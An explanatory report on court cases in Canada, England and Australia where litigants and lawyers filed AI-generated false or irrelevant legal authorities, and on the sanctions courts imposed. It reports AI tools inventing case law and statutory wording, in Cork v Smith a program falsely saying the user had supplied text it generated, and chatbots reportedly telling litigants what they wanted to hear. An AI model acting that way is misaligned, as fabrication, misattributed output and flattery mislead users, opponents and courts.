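Judges have much less sympathy for people who knew that their cases were false. A man in Quebec, representing himself in an appeal over the division of property after his divorce, cited four decisions that ChatGPT had invented, two of them supposedly from the Supreme Court of Canada. According to The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026), a lawyer he consulted told him that the decisions did not exist, but he still included them in the argument he filed. On 11 August 2026, the Quebec Court of Appeal ordered him to pay his former wife C$1,000. Schmitz's *Quebec Appeal Court dings family self-rep $1K plus costs* (2026) reports that the court also ordered him to pay her legal costs of the appeal because it considered the citations "deliberate".

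Gunnarsson and the man in Quebec had both used AI, and neither was a lawyer. Gunnarsson removed his three cases within hours, but the man in Quebec relied on his even after learning they were invented. Judge Castel had made the same distinction in Mata.

For some litigants, the consequences have gone beyond money. That same August, a Nova Scotia court threw out a man's whole appeal after he blamed AI for misleading filings. The court described the case as "fundamentally tainted by the appellant's conduct", according to *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI* (Mach, 2026). Charlotin also lists a Florida appellant whom the court barred in May 2026 from filing anything further without a lawyer.

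Canada's Federal Court has gone nearly as far. *Federal Court bars vexatious litigant over numerous proceedings, AI submissions* (Khan, 2026) reports that the court barred one man from starting or continuing any case there without permission. His AI-tainted filings were only part of the reason, as he had also brought repeated complaints and lawsuits. Such an order responds to a pattern of behaviour, so it is a poor guide to what a first-time litigant with a false citation should expect.

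### The case for leniency

People often represent themselves because they cannot afford a lawyer, and many turn to AI for the same reason. According to a March 2026 analysis in Law360 Canada, someone without legal training has no reason to suspect that the cases in a confidently presented, well-formatted list of citations might be false. Ontario requires parties to certify that the cases they cite are authentic, but a litigant who believes the chatbot's citations are real will sign that certificate sincerely.

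Jennifer Leitch runs the National Self-Represented Litigants Project, a Canadian charity. In *The Inevitability of AI in Court* (2025), she discussed the Copilot case and argued that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor litigants, because law firms can buy more accurate tools that the public cannot get. She also objected to judges who had declined to read submissions because AI wrote them. Where a court does not require disclosure, a represented party can use a paid tool without saying so, while a litigant who discloses using ChatGPT may have their submissions go unread.

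The lack of paid databases is a weaker excuse than it seems, because Harber could have searched the tribunal's website for free and the Geismayrs could have used CanLII. Both had the harder problem of not knowing that they needed to check. Free access also helps less when the cases are real, because the person still has to work out whether a decision supports the point. The self-represented workers in the Australian employment claims discussed under Khan v Aldi had trouble with this.

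In a speech to the advisory board of JusticeNet, a Canadian network of reduced-fee lawyers, Sookman (2026) questioned whether courts should hold people without lawyers to lawyers' standards. Sookman accepted that courts must protect the integrity of their proceedings, but argued that the rules were creating further problems for people who had never heard of them. The speech lists several recent decisions that took the opposite view. In Okogun (2026), for instance, the Federal Court held that its duty to protect the legal process is "constant", whether or not a party has a lawyer.

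### Who pays for a false citation

The reply to these arguments is that someone other than the person who made the error usually has to find it. In Gunnarsson, HMRC had to search for three decisions just before a hearing. HMRC is a large public body with its own databases and lawyers, but a former spouse or a small landlord may have to pay a lawyer to do the same work, and may be no better able to afford one than the person who filed the cases. Jones and Tilakapala noted that an opponent might sometimes miss the error entirely, and that in other cases the hearing might have to be postponed.

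Judges also have to check references. *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026) quotes Chief Justice Marie-Anne Paquette of the Superior Court of Quebec as saying that if a judge cannot take references at face value, "every authority in a filing must potentially be checked". Justice Steven Hinkley of the Alberta Court of Justice said that reading submissions "used to be one job" and is now two.

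Both judges also saw benefits. Paquette found many filings clearer and better organised than a few years ago, and Hinkley said that documents from self-represented litigants now look the way they should. But Hinkley thought that these litigants understood their cases no better than before and had become harder to talk out of bad arguments. He suspected that chatbots were telling them what they wanted to hear. These are impressions, and neither judge can tell for certain which filings AI helped to write. In a survey by Leitch's charity of people who had come to its website for help, 51.4 percent of respondents had reported using AI by June 2026.

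Long filings also burden courts and tribunals, even when every citation is real. In 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from British employment tribunals, ruled on a 132,000-word ChatGPT argument. Reading it once at 250 words a minute would take almost nine hours, not counting the time to look up cases. The work of writing used to limit how much one person could file. Chatbots remove most of that limit without reducing the time a judge needs to read each filing.

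In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal warned litigants about AI filings and said that AI has itself created problems of access to justice (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). Other people are waiting for the same judges, as Redston also pointed out in Harber.

Several Canadian tribunals have held that their duty to give reasons does not oblige them to respond to arguments with no basis in law. In Whitaker (2026), one of the strata cases that Sookman cites, the tribunal read everything the litigant had sent but discussed only what was relevant. This saves some time without ignoring the litigant, so it largely meets Leitch's objection. It doesn't help the opponent, who has usually checked the citations by then. A modest costs order would compensate the opponent a little, and it seems fairest where the litigant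 ignored a clear warning.

### Appeals that succeeded

AI has also helped people win cases. Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, fell behind on her rent and lost her eviction case. She then prepared her own appeal with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and might not have managed one without them. NBC News reported in October 2025 that she had overturned the eviction and avoided about $55,000 in penalties and more than $18,000 in overdue rent.

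A single success cannot show how often AI helps, or how much of the result was due to the software rather than the strength of White's case. A win also does not mean that the filings were free of errors. A worker in British Columbia won a compensation appeal in 2026 even though the tribunal warned him about the apparent use of AI in his submissions. Sookman quotes the tribunal as saying that such submissions can be needlessly long and poorly argued. Databases of false citations would not include a success like White's, because they collect only filings in which a court noticed something wrong.

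## Ayinde v Haringey (2025): the duty of English lawyers to check

Gunnarsson did not owe the tribunal a lawyer's professional duties. On 6 June 2025, about two weeks after his hearing, the High Court in London set out what those duties require of lawyers who use AI. Its judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) covered two cases, a homeless man's claim for temporary housing and an £89.4 million claim against a bank. Dame Victoria Sharp, who heads the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson heard them together under the "Hamid jurisdiction", the court's power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe to it.

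The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source before using them to advise a client or argue a case. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on AI research done by others, just as lawyers are responsible for a trainee's work when they rely on it. Authoritative sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers.

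### Five cases about homelessness

Frederick Ayinde asked Haringey council to review its decision that he had no priority need for housing. The council did not house him during the review, and he challenged this in court. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, ran the case. In England solicitors usually manage a case and barristers draft the arguments, so the centre instructed Sarah Forey, a barrister still in pupillage, the final stage of training.

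Forey wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, but under the section, a council "may" do so. She then cited five decisions that do not exist, one of them supposedly from the Court of Appeal. The reference she gave for "El Gendi v Camden", [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates.

The council's solicitor could not find the five cases and wrote to the law centre twice in February 2025. Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal there, and her supervising solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, asked Forey for copies. Forey sent none but drafted a reply to the council and asked one of them to review it because she was still learning. Amadigwe told Hussain to change "me" and "I" to "we" and send it. In the email, the law centre called the false citations "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them.

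By the time the parties came to court in April, the council had housed Ayinde and only the costs were in dispute. Forey said she had dragged *El Gendi* into her document from a list of cases she kept. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), Mr Justice Ritchie of the High Court rejected this explanation, reasoning that a nonexistent case could not have come from her research. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

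Nobody has established that Forey used AI. She denied it, and Ritchie said he could not decide the point. Sharp and Johnson noticed the formulaic prose and the American spelling "emphasized", which Forey did not use in her letters. Like "favor" in Harber, these are weak clues. On the evening before the May hearing that led to the June judgment, Forey added that she might have read AI summaries in internet search results without realising what they were. She could not produce her list of cases because she had deleted it in April on the advice of a senior member of her chambers, the group of barristers with whom she practised.

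Forey also argued that the legal principles were sound and only the case names were wrong, like a mislabelled tin that contains the right product. The court thought this missed the point. The comparison was also inaccurate, because Forey had misstated section 188(3), and the real case she said she had meant to cite concerns a different subsection.

### A client who did his lawyer's research

Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and QNB Capital over a financing agreement. He asked the court to cancel an order that had given the defendants more time to file evidence, and supported the request with witness statements from himself and his solicitor, Abid Hussain of Primus Solicitors. The statements and letters to the court contained 45 citations. Eighteen cited cases that do not exist, and many of the others cited real cases that did not contain the quoted words or support the point.

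Mrs Justice Dias dismissed the request and had a judicial assistant check every reference. One of the invented decisions was attributed to her. Al-Haroun admitted that he had found the citations with public AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and said he had trusted them completely. Hussain had copied Al-Haroun's research without checking it. The court called it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had relied on the client for legal research, "rather than the other way around".

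A barrister who had also seen the documents advised against making the request but apparently did not point out the false cases. The court did not refer him to his regulator, because he had not put the material before a judge and there was a dispute about exactly what he had advised.

### From criticism to prison

The judgment lists the court's possible responses, which range from criticism to a criminal investigation.

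| Response | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Public admonition | Available in any case, but rarely enough by itself |
| Wasted costs order | The lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused another party unnecessary expense |
| Striking out the case | The court needs to protect its own process from abuse |
| Referral to the regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before the court |
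| Contempt proceedings | The lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true; up to two years in prison |
| Referral to the police | The lawyer deliberately used false material to interfere with justice; the maximum sentence is life |

In choosing a response, judges consider how the false material reached the court, what it cost other people and whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation. In an earlier case, a solicitor named Bandla, who was appealing against being struck off, cited 25 cases that do not exist and never withdrew them, so Mr Justice Fordham struck out his grounds of appeal. Prison is rarer. The court knew of one barrister who had gone to prison for 12 months over a fake authority, and that case did not involve AI.

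Contempt requires more than carelessness, and the court must be sure of it to the criminal standard. A judge first asks whether a contempt may have been committed, then whether it is worth bringing proceedings. The case against Abid Hussain failed at the first stage because the court accepted that he had not known the citations were false. The judges also observed that an attempt to deceive Dias with a decision attributed to her was bound to fail.

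Forey's case passed the first stage. The court saw two possible explanations, either of which would be contempt: she had deliberately included fake cases, or she had used AI and lied about it in a signed statement. A third possibility is that she copied AI-written search summaries without recognising them, but her lawyers did not directly argue this and offered no evidence for it.

The court still decided against proceedings. The disputed facts would have been hard to settle in a summary hearing, and proceedings against Forey alone could not have examined the people who had trained and supervised her. She was very junior, was apparently working beyond her competence, and already faced public criticism and an investigation. The judges also said their main aim was to make lawyers understand the consequences of unchecked AI research, and warned that their leniency was not a precedent.

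The judges referred Forey to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, and Amadigwe and Abid Hussain to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). They cleared Sunnelah Hussain, who had passed every problem on to the lawyers. It is unclear whether the regulators have since disciplined any of the three lawyers.

### What the court asked of the people in charge

English lawyers had received several warnings by then. The SRA and the Bar Standards Board had written about invented cases in 2023, and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, issued guidance in January 2024. The guidance for judges dates from December 2023 and was revised in April 2025. It describes AI as a poor way to find new information that the user cannot verify, though it may help remind someone of material they would recognise as correct. It also tells judges not to enter private information into public chatbots.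 The court considered this advice equally relevant to lawyers.

Sharp and Johnson concluded that publishing guidance was not enough. They required heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands their duties when using AI. In future Hamid hearings, the court will ask whether those leaders have done so. The judges did not prescribe specific measures, such as training, software that checks citations or a second reader for every filing.

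### The cases that followed

Since *Ayinde*, judges have referred more lawyers to their regulators. The Upper Tribunal referred two immigration solicitors in a ruling dated 17 November 2025, according to Beyond Corporate's *Immigration solicitors face investigation by the SRA*. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* (2026), one, Tahir Mohammed, admitted pasting emails about Home Office decisions into ChatGPT to "improve" them. The other, Zubair Rasheed, had signed a claim form containing false or irrelevant authorities.

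The Upper Tribunal (2026) has also changed its forms so that a legal representative must sign a statement about the authorities cited. A lawyer who signs this statement in a case with false authorities should ordinarily expect a referral. In the same ruling, the tribunal treated uploading confidential documents to ChatGPT as putting them in the public domain. This is too broad as a description of the technology, because a private chat does not appear on the open internet, but the lawyer has still given a client's information to an outside company.

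In Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop, Judge Grimshaw referred two solicitors and their firm to the SRA. Solicitor News reports that one of the solicitors had not checked a paralegal's research. Citing Ayinde, the judge declined to start contempt proceedings because there was too little evidence that the solicitors had knowingly misled the court. CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd* describes a warning that any lawyer connected with false authorities risks a referral or contempt, even one who helped without being paid or named.

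The first disciplinary ruling on AI concerned a lawyer who used it to defend himself. Abhishek Kumar, a foreign lawyer registered to practise in England, faced disciplinary charges after he was convicted of knowingly employing someone whose immigration status barred them from the job. His written answer to the SRA contained false citations and misleading quotations generated by AI. When the SRA asked him to explain, he used AI to write an email that contained more errors, according to the Law Society Gazette.

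The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck Kumar off, as *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) reported in September. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Legal Futures) notes that either the conviction or the AI misconduct would have been enough to strike him off. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) cited Ayinde's call for urgent action and accepted that the issue was of "profound public importance". Kumar repeated his mistake after being directly challenged, so the ruling does not settle what should happen to a solicitor who makes one careless error and admits it.

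The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator*. Charlotin's database, which also covers people without lawyers, has 100 UK entries. City AM's *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI evidence in his own disciplinary case* reports that the SRA issued a formal warning in August.

### Cork v Smith: an invented rule

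The High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), also known as Re an Office-Holder, shows in unusual detail how an error got through a large law firm. Pinsent Masons had asked the court to transfer a group of insolvency appointments from one practitioner to another. Its draft order would also have released the outgoing practitioner from liability. On 20 March 2026 Judge Mullen, of the Insolvency and Companies Court, asked what power the court had to do this for companies in liquidation.

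The firm answered on 30 March that rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules 2016 gave an express power, and quoted wording for it. The quoted words appear nowhere in the Rules. Rule 12.37(5) actually concerns who may apply when one of the outgoing office-holders is an administrator. Unlike the lawyers in Ayinde, the firm had cited a real provision with invented text.

A junior solicitor, called Lawyer A in the judgment, had obtained the text from an AI program that the firm was testing. The 59 pages of transcripts show that the program first suggested rule 12.39, which is about inspecting court files. Lawyer A then asked about rule 12.37, which the application named, and the program described a power of release in the fifth paragraph of that rule. When Lawyer A asked for the exact words, the program produced the false text, with a note that the wording needed checking on the government's legislation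 website.

On 30 March the program gave the same text and similar warnings. It then tried to look up the rule and failed. When Lawyer A asked where the quotation came from, the program replied that Lawyer A had supplied it, although the program had generated it ten days earlier. Lawyer A called the passage "more a paraphrase", removed the quotation marks and sent the letter nine minutes after the last warning. In Ayinde, the court had doubted that telling a chatbot not to answer when unsure would materially reduce the risk. Here the program gave warnings of uncertainty without being told to, but the false text still reached the judge.

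Two senior lawyers had approved the letter. Steven Cottee, a partner with more than 25 years' experience, accepted the quotation as genuine and replied that the documents looked "good to go". Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, read the letter only briefly because Cottee had already checked it. She had once looked for this power without finding it, and assumed that Lawyer A had found something she had missed. Neither knew that Lawyer A had used AI.

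Mullen looked up the rule and told the firm on 14 April that the text did not exist. Lawyer A pasted the real rule into the program, and this time its output stated that the wording was not there and recommended withdrawing the claim. Lawyer A instead asked it to explain why the firm had cited the rule. Lawyer A had told Poulton that the passage was a summary, and she wrote that the reply should explain how the firm had drawn it from "X Y and Z". Lawyer A pasted her message into the program, which filled in the missing provisions. The firm's second letter therefore described legal reasoning that had never taken place.

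The judge, Mullen, considered whether Lawyer A had been creating a cover story. The transcripts could support that reading, but Lawyer A had also written that they did not want to mislead, and seemed to have relied on the program for nearly all the thinking. Mullen made no final finding, partly because Lawyer A had given no evidence, and considered contempt proceedings disproportionate. The firm had already reported itself to the SRA, so Mullen publicly criticised the firm and the two supervisors and left the investigation to the SRA. The investigation was still under way when City AM reported on Kumar.

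Mullen wrote that a truthful first reply and an apology might have ended the matter, provided the firm paid its clients' costs. Castel had said much the same about the lawyers in Mata.

### Whether the duty reaches the firm

Pinsent Masons already had the kind of policy that Ayinde seems to call for. It warned that AI can fabricate believable output, and required a suitably qualified person to check AI-assisted work for clients. But Poulton, who had been a solicitor since 2018, said she had not known about hallucinations. Mason writes in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* that the case alarmed many law firm leaders, because most earlier cases had involved individuals using AI with little oversight.

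In principle, the duty extends beyond the person who used the AI. Solicitors remain accountable for work that others do for them, and Ritchie ordered both Forey and the law centre to pay. The order also seems to have changed how the centre works. Amadigwe said it had never checked barristers' citations, and he had since told his colleagues to check all of them. Looking up five cases takes little time, even for a charity with few staff and many clients. The court pointed out that legal aid had paid for both the solicitors and the barrister in Ayinde's case.

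Courts find it harder to examine how a lawyer was supervised. Forey said that nobody had checked any of her written work, and that in the second half of her pupillage she had a very busy practice and no supervision. Her chambers disputed her account of its supervision. The judges could not resolve this dispute in contempt proceedings against her, so they asked the Bar Standards Board to examine her supervisors' conduct and how chambers had allocated work to her. Mullen likewise left the SRA to consider what training Lawyer A had received, although the two questions the judge singled out both concerned Lawyer A's honesty.

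A firm also has a financial reason to let staff do research quickly, while a junior lawyer who files a false citation may lose a career. Costs orders the size of Ritchie's are unlikely to change that incentive for a large commercial firm. Bad publicity may have more effect, and Pinsent Masons' clients in Cork moved to another firm. A court or regulator will test firms better when it asks how much time supervisors had for checking and whether they used it. Ayinde allows a court to ask such questions, but a written policy does not show that a firm's lawyers follow it.

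### A possible rule for court documents

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has considered whether lawyers need a specific rule on AI. According to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, it set up a working group after a meeting in January 2025. The group's consultation closed on 14 April 2026. Whittaker explains in *Court documents and AI* that the group proposed a declaration mainly where AI has generated evidence a party wants the court to rely on. The Council's *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) exempts uses such as transcription and spell checking.

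The proposals are stricter for witness statements. Hill Dickinson's *CJC consultation on AI in litigation* (2026) summarises them as barring AI from generating, editing or rephrasing any part of a statement. Stephenson Harwood reports that the working group suggested lawyers' existing duties may be sufficient for written legal arguments.

Such a rule might have caught the witness statements in Al-Haroun, if the solicitor had asked his client where the research came from. It would probably not have covered Forey's grounds, which were legal argument, or Pinsent Masons' letters, which answered a judge's question about the law. The Upper Tribunal's signed statement is better suited to false authorities because it applies however the lawyer found them. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*, an update on the review, said the final report was not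 expected until later in 2026.

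## Khan v Aldi (2026): real authorities, wrong question

Sadnan Khan, who sued the supermarket chain Aldi without a lawyer, cited real decisions of Australia's High Court, and some of his AI-written legal arguments were roughly correct. But the arguments were about the date his job ended, while his right to bring the claim depended on the date Aldi told him it would end. On 19 August 2026 the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, ordered him to pay A$1,230 of Aldi's legal costs ([2026] FWC 3144).

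### Three days short

Khan started work as a store assistant on 29 September 2025. At about 4 pm on 26 March 2026, Aldi told him it was dismissing him. He filed an unfair dismissal claim at 10:02 that night.

An Australian employee can bring such a claim only after completing a minimum period of employment. Section 383 of the Fair Work Act 2009 sets the period at six months, or twelve if the employer is a small business. The twelve-month threshold was at issue in another case before the Fair Work Commission (2026). Tiwari explains in *What Khan v Aldi tells employment lawyers about AI legal research* that, under the same section, the count stops when the employer gives notice of the dismissal or immediately before the dismissal, whichever is earlier.

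| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Khan starts work |
| 26 March 2026 | Aldi gives notice and the count stops; Khan files his claim |
| 29 March 2026 | Khan would have reached six months |
| April 2026 | Khan's employment ends, according to his AI-written submissions |
| 31 July 2026 | The Commission member deciding the case warns him twice |
| 2 August 2026 | Khan files a submission disputing the warning |
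| 5 August 2026 | Khan concedes at the hearing and withdraws |
| 19 August 2026 | The Commission orders him to pay costs |

Khan would have lost even if the Commission had accepted that his employment formally continued into April. The test uses the earlier of the two possible end points, which would still have been 26 March. To qualify, he needed to show that Aldi had given him notice three days later than it did, and neither side disputed the date of notice.

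The rule also applies to someone who stays at work during a notice period. An employee given four weeks' notice after five and a half months will still be working at six months, but cannot claim unfair dismissal.

### An argument about April

Khan claimed in his submissions that his employment ended in April, after the six-month mark (HCAMag, *Worker must pay ALDI's costs after running dismissal claim on AI*). In one submission, he stated that the conversation on 26 March had "left the effective date of termination unresolved" (Neilson, 2026, *AI dependence results in ‘very rare’ costs order for fired ALDI employee*).

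This was a plausible mistake, because another provision of the same Act gives employees 21 days from the date a dismissal takes effect to file a claim. A lawyer asked whether Khan had filed in time would have started with that date, even though it was irrelevant to whether he had worked long enough. Much writing about Australian dismissals discusses the effective date for this reason, which may have made a language model more likely to write about it, but nobody has established that this is what happened.

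Aldi had hired a firm that specialises in employment law, but the firm's first written submissions also addressed the wrong date. Tiwari thinks Khan's material led the firm into the error. It may have done, but the lawyers could also have confused the two dates on their own. Their mistake makes it harder to treat the error as unique to chatbots or to people without legal training.

Tiwari, who works for LawY, which sells AI research tools to lawyers, also argues that correct law aimed at the wrong issue "fails no check at all". That is true of the check that exposed the cases in Mata and Harber, because someone who searched for Khan's High Court decisions would have found them. But anyone who compared section 383 with the submissions could have seen the problem, and so could anyone who read the Commission's free online guide, which has a page called "How do you calculate the minimum period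 of employment?"

The appeal-deadline example from Taranukhin and Shwartz has the same structure. A reader can see the mismatch only if they know which legal question applies, and people who rely on a chatbot for legal advice usually do so because they do not know.

### Warnings and replies

Khan's claim form still contained messages to him from the program that had drafted it. CCIWA's *FWC makes stance on AI use in claims following cost order ruling* (2026) quotes a line introducing a "final clean copy-paste version", with "today's date inserted as the dismissal date". ACS's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* reproduces another line, stating that the program had updated the section on the outcome he wanted.

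Two days after Khan filed, Commission staff emailed him to say that the tribunal might have no power to hear his case. The case later went to Deputy President Michael Easton, who considered it "hopeless" on Khan's own version of the facts.

Easton emailed Khan twice on Friday 31 July, five days before the hearing. He set out section 383 in plain English and referred Khan to Corner v SkyCity Adelaide, a 2011 decision of the tribunal's Full Bench, which hears appeals. He explained that it made no difference when Khan's notice pay arrived or when the job formally ended. He invited Khan to withdraw and warned that there was a "very strong likelihood" he would lose and a "very strong argument" for making him pay costs.

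Khan replied with an AI-written email that repeated the argument about the wrong date. According to HCAMag's *Worker who used AI in 'hopeless' claim ordered to pay employer's legal*, Easton found that the email did not engage "at all" with what the Commission had told Khan. Khan then made two more AI-written submissions.

The one Khan filed on Sunday 2 August did at least address the earlier decision. It was headed as reasons why the authority Easton had relied on "does not properly apply to the present matter". Lawyers call this distinguishing a case, a common and legitimate way of arguing that an earlier decision does not control the present one because the two differ in some way that matters. It did not help Khan, because the words of section 383 would still have stopped the count on 26 March.

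At the hearing on Wednesday 5 August, Khan conceded that he had not completed six months, and withdrew. Neilson reports Easton's remark that Khan would already have known everything said at the hearing about his prospects. He may have given up only then because he had been passing the Commission's emails to the program and filing its responses without reading either closely, and the hearing may have been the first time he had to answer for himself. Easton similarly wrote that it was "quite possible" Khan had adopted AI as a "quasi-legal advisor" and then "blindly submitted" its output.

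### What was "just plain wrong"

Easton wrote that Khan should have read the AI-generated material himself and compared it with the general information on the Commission's website and the specific information Easton had sent him. If Khan had done so, he would have realised that "his AI arguments were just plain wrong". News reports quoted this phrase, which is narrower in context than it sounds on its own.

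Easton was assessing the arguments only as an answer to the question of eligibility. In the same decision he wrote that the 2 August submission was "not complete AI slop", because some of its arguments were "more or less correct, though irrelevant" and its High Court cases were real.

The two descriptions are compatible because a statement about when employment ends can be accurate and still give a wrong answer when someone uses it to work out whether an employee has served six months under section 383. The error lay in the step from the law Khan cited to the conclusion that he could sue. Someone marking the submission sentence by sentence might have scored it fairly well, although it was useless to Khan.

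This kind of error is also hard to fit into a list of false citations, because no case was fabricated. It isn't quite misrepresented authority either, because Easton did not find that Khan had misstated what the High Court cases say. A tribunal that rejects an irrelevant argument may never mention AI, and many such filings have probably left no trace in the public record. Khan's left one because his program's drafting notes revealed that he had used AI and because Aldi asked for its costs.

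### How the Commission arrived at A$1,230

Each side in an unfair dismissal case normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. This lets workers bring claims without fearing a large bill. Section 400A of the Act makes an exception where one party's unreasonable act or omission in conducting or continuing the case caused the other to incur costs. Easton could therefore order Khan to pay costs only after finding that Khan had behaved unreasonably and that this had cost Aldi money.

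Aldi sought only the costs it incurred after the emails of 31 July, so Easton did not have to decide whether relying on AI before then had been unreasonable. He was prepared to accept that Khan had not known any better, and wrote that using AI to help draft correspondence and submissions "is not, of itself, unreasonable". *Self-represented litigant makes an AI-generated claim* (2026), a note for employers by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, likewise advises that AI use alone will not attract a costs order.

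Easton held that it was unreasonable for Khan to carry on after a specialist tribunal had explained, twice and clearly, why the claim could not succeed. A party is generally entitled to try to change a judge's mind after a preliminary view such as Easton's, and that would have helped Khan if he had disputed the date on which Aldi gave him notice or offered another reading of section 383. He did neither, so Aldi had to prepare for a hearing on an argument that could not have changed the result.

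Between the Friday emails and the Wednesday hearing, he had a weekend and two working days to reconsider, which is little time to find a free adviser. But Commission staff had first raised the problem in March, and Easton's emails were clear enough to understand without a lawyer.

The sum covered two hours for preparing the digital hearing book (the bundle of documents for the hearing) and four hours for reading, preparing and attending, which works out at A$205 an hour. Schedule 3.1 of the Fair Work Regulations limits what a party can recover, and Easton was "quite certain" that Aldi had spent significantly more.

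Easton meant the order mainly as a deterrent, hoping it would discourage Khan and "other applicants in the same position" from acting unreasonably. CCIWA, a business association in Western Australia, notes that the official explanation of the 2012 law on costs lists deterrence as one of the law's purposes, along with settling claims efficiently. It is doubtful that A$1,230 will deter many people, because a worker who trusts a chatbot's account of the law does not expect to be the one acting unreasonably. The order may be more useful to employers and Commission members, who can now cite it in warnings.

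Easton called the order a "very rare step" and wrote that the case had no winner. If Khan had withdrawn after the first email, he would have got his filing fee back and owed nothing.

The Commission has been more willing to consider costs where it suspected dishonesty. In Hoverd v M & J D Pty Ltd (2026), Deputy President Lake found that contract terms an applicant had extracted with AI did not match the contract. Ashurst, a law firm, reports that Lake treated the misrepresentations as evidence of dishonesty and invited the employer to apply for costs. Easton made no comparable finding about Khan.

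### The program or the user

Khan's prompts are not public, so nobody can tell how much of the error came from him and how much from the program. He may have given it the dates and asked whether he had worked long enough, in which case the program misapplied the law. Or he may have told it that his job ended in April and asked for a submission on that basis. Models often build on a user's mistaken premise, and a program that did so here would have produced much the same text.

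The leftover line in the claim form refers to "today's date" as the dismissal date, and Khan filed the form on 26 March, so the form seems to have given the date that defeated his claim. His filings focused on the later date only after the Commission had raised the minimum period. The date the job ended was the obvious thing left to argue about, so this is slight evidence that he had shown the program the objection and asked for a reply. Steven Schwartz got a similar result in Mata by asking ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing.

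It is also possible that Khan asked a neutral question about the objection and the program defended the claim anyway. The heading of the 2 August submission suggests only that the program had received Easton's email or a description of it. If the conversation included the full email, the program had the correct rule and still argued against applying it. That would be a more serious failure than not knowing the rule, but if Khan asked for the best available counter-argument, the program was following the request.

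The division did not matter for the costs order. Easton held that Khan was responsible for assessing his own eligibility and for making sure that his filings addressed the Commission's concerns.

### Claims that should not have started

Khan missed the threshold by three days, a much smaller margin than in the Australian case Deysel v Electra Lift Co. [2025] FWC 2289, where Branden Deysel missed a filing deadline by almost 900 days. Deysel brought a general protections claim, in which a worker alleges that an employer acted for a prohibited reason, such as punishing a complaint about working conditions. A worker has 21 days to file if the claim concerns a dismissal. The Commission can extend the time only in exceptional circumstances, and Deysel had none.

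One factor in deciding on an extension is whether the underlying claim has merit. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence folly called out by Fair Work Commission* quotes Deputy President Tony Slevin's record that Deysel had confirmed using ChatGPT to prepare the application. Slevin thought this was clear anyway from the application's deficiencies.

AI did not decide the outcome, because the delay would have been a severe problem whoever wrote the application. Byrnes suggests in *Use of AI criticised by FWC* that AI may have done harm earlier, by leading or encouraging Deysel to bring the claim at all. This is plausible but unproven. As with Khan, it would help to know whether Deysel asked if he still had time to sue or only asked for help suing.

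Wayan Buschman's 2026 claim against Good to Great Schools Australia is closer to Khan's. Swaab's *More AI slop in the Fair Work jurisdiction* quotes Deputy President Dobson's reasons for dismissing it. Buschman had worked through Upwork, an American online platform for freelancers. Dobson found that Upwork had engaged her, which put the dispute outside the Fair Work Act and beyond the Commission's power. AI had supplied case law that was "incorrectly applied" and gave "false hope".

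Buschman had certified that she had checked the AI's work carefully. The proceedings showed that she had read only the excerpts the program presented, and had not thoroughly read or understood the decisions. Looking up a case takes a minute, but working out whether it covers someone hired through a foreign platform can take a lawyer hours. Her certificate had the same weakness as Ontario's, since a litigant can sign it sincerely and still be wrong. In disclosure duties announced five days after the ruling in Khan, the Commission also asks parties to confirm that AI-generated content is relevant.

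These three claims failed on preliminary questions: how long one claimant had worked, when another had filed, and who had hired the third. Such questions come first in law, but they are easy to skip when someone asks a chatbot for help telling a story about unfair treatment. Three cases are too few to show that models are especially bad at preliminary questions, and these mistakes are more likely to appear in published decisions because tribunals decide such points early and often.

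Applicants who use AI can still win in the Commission. ACS, the professional body for Australia's technology workers, reported that an IT lecturer at Macquarie University had recently used AI to win a case against the university's lawyers.

### "Blind faith" in a legal expert

A delivery driver named Ba had a different problem, with his evidence. He sued two Sterling Parts companies in the Federal Circuit and Family Court, alleging that they had wrongly treated him as an independent contractor and had ended his work because he asked about his rights. In February 2026 he filed a list of 38 documents, each supposed to prove a key point. He cited the list's reference numbers throughout his statement of claim.

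The companies asked for the documents, first by letter and then by a formal notice. *Judge issues “cautionary tale about the dangers of befriending Artificial Intelligence”* (Capelin, Setter and Torrisi, 2026) reports that a solicitor for one company reminded Ba that he had called his chatbot his "industry expert", and warned him that using it to generate evidence could lead to a claim for costs. On 17 June the court ordered him to produce the documents or explain which ones he could not get. Ba sent a letter that mentioned photographs but did not attach them. The only listed document he produced was an email ending his work.

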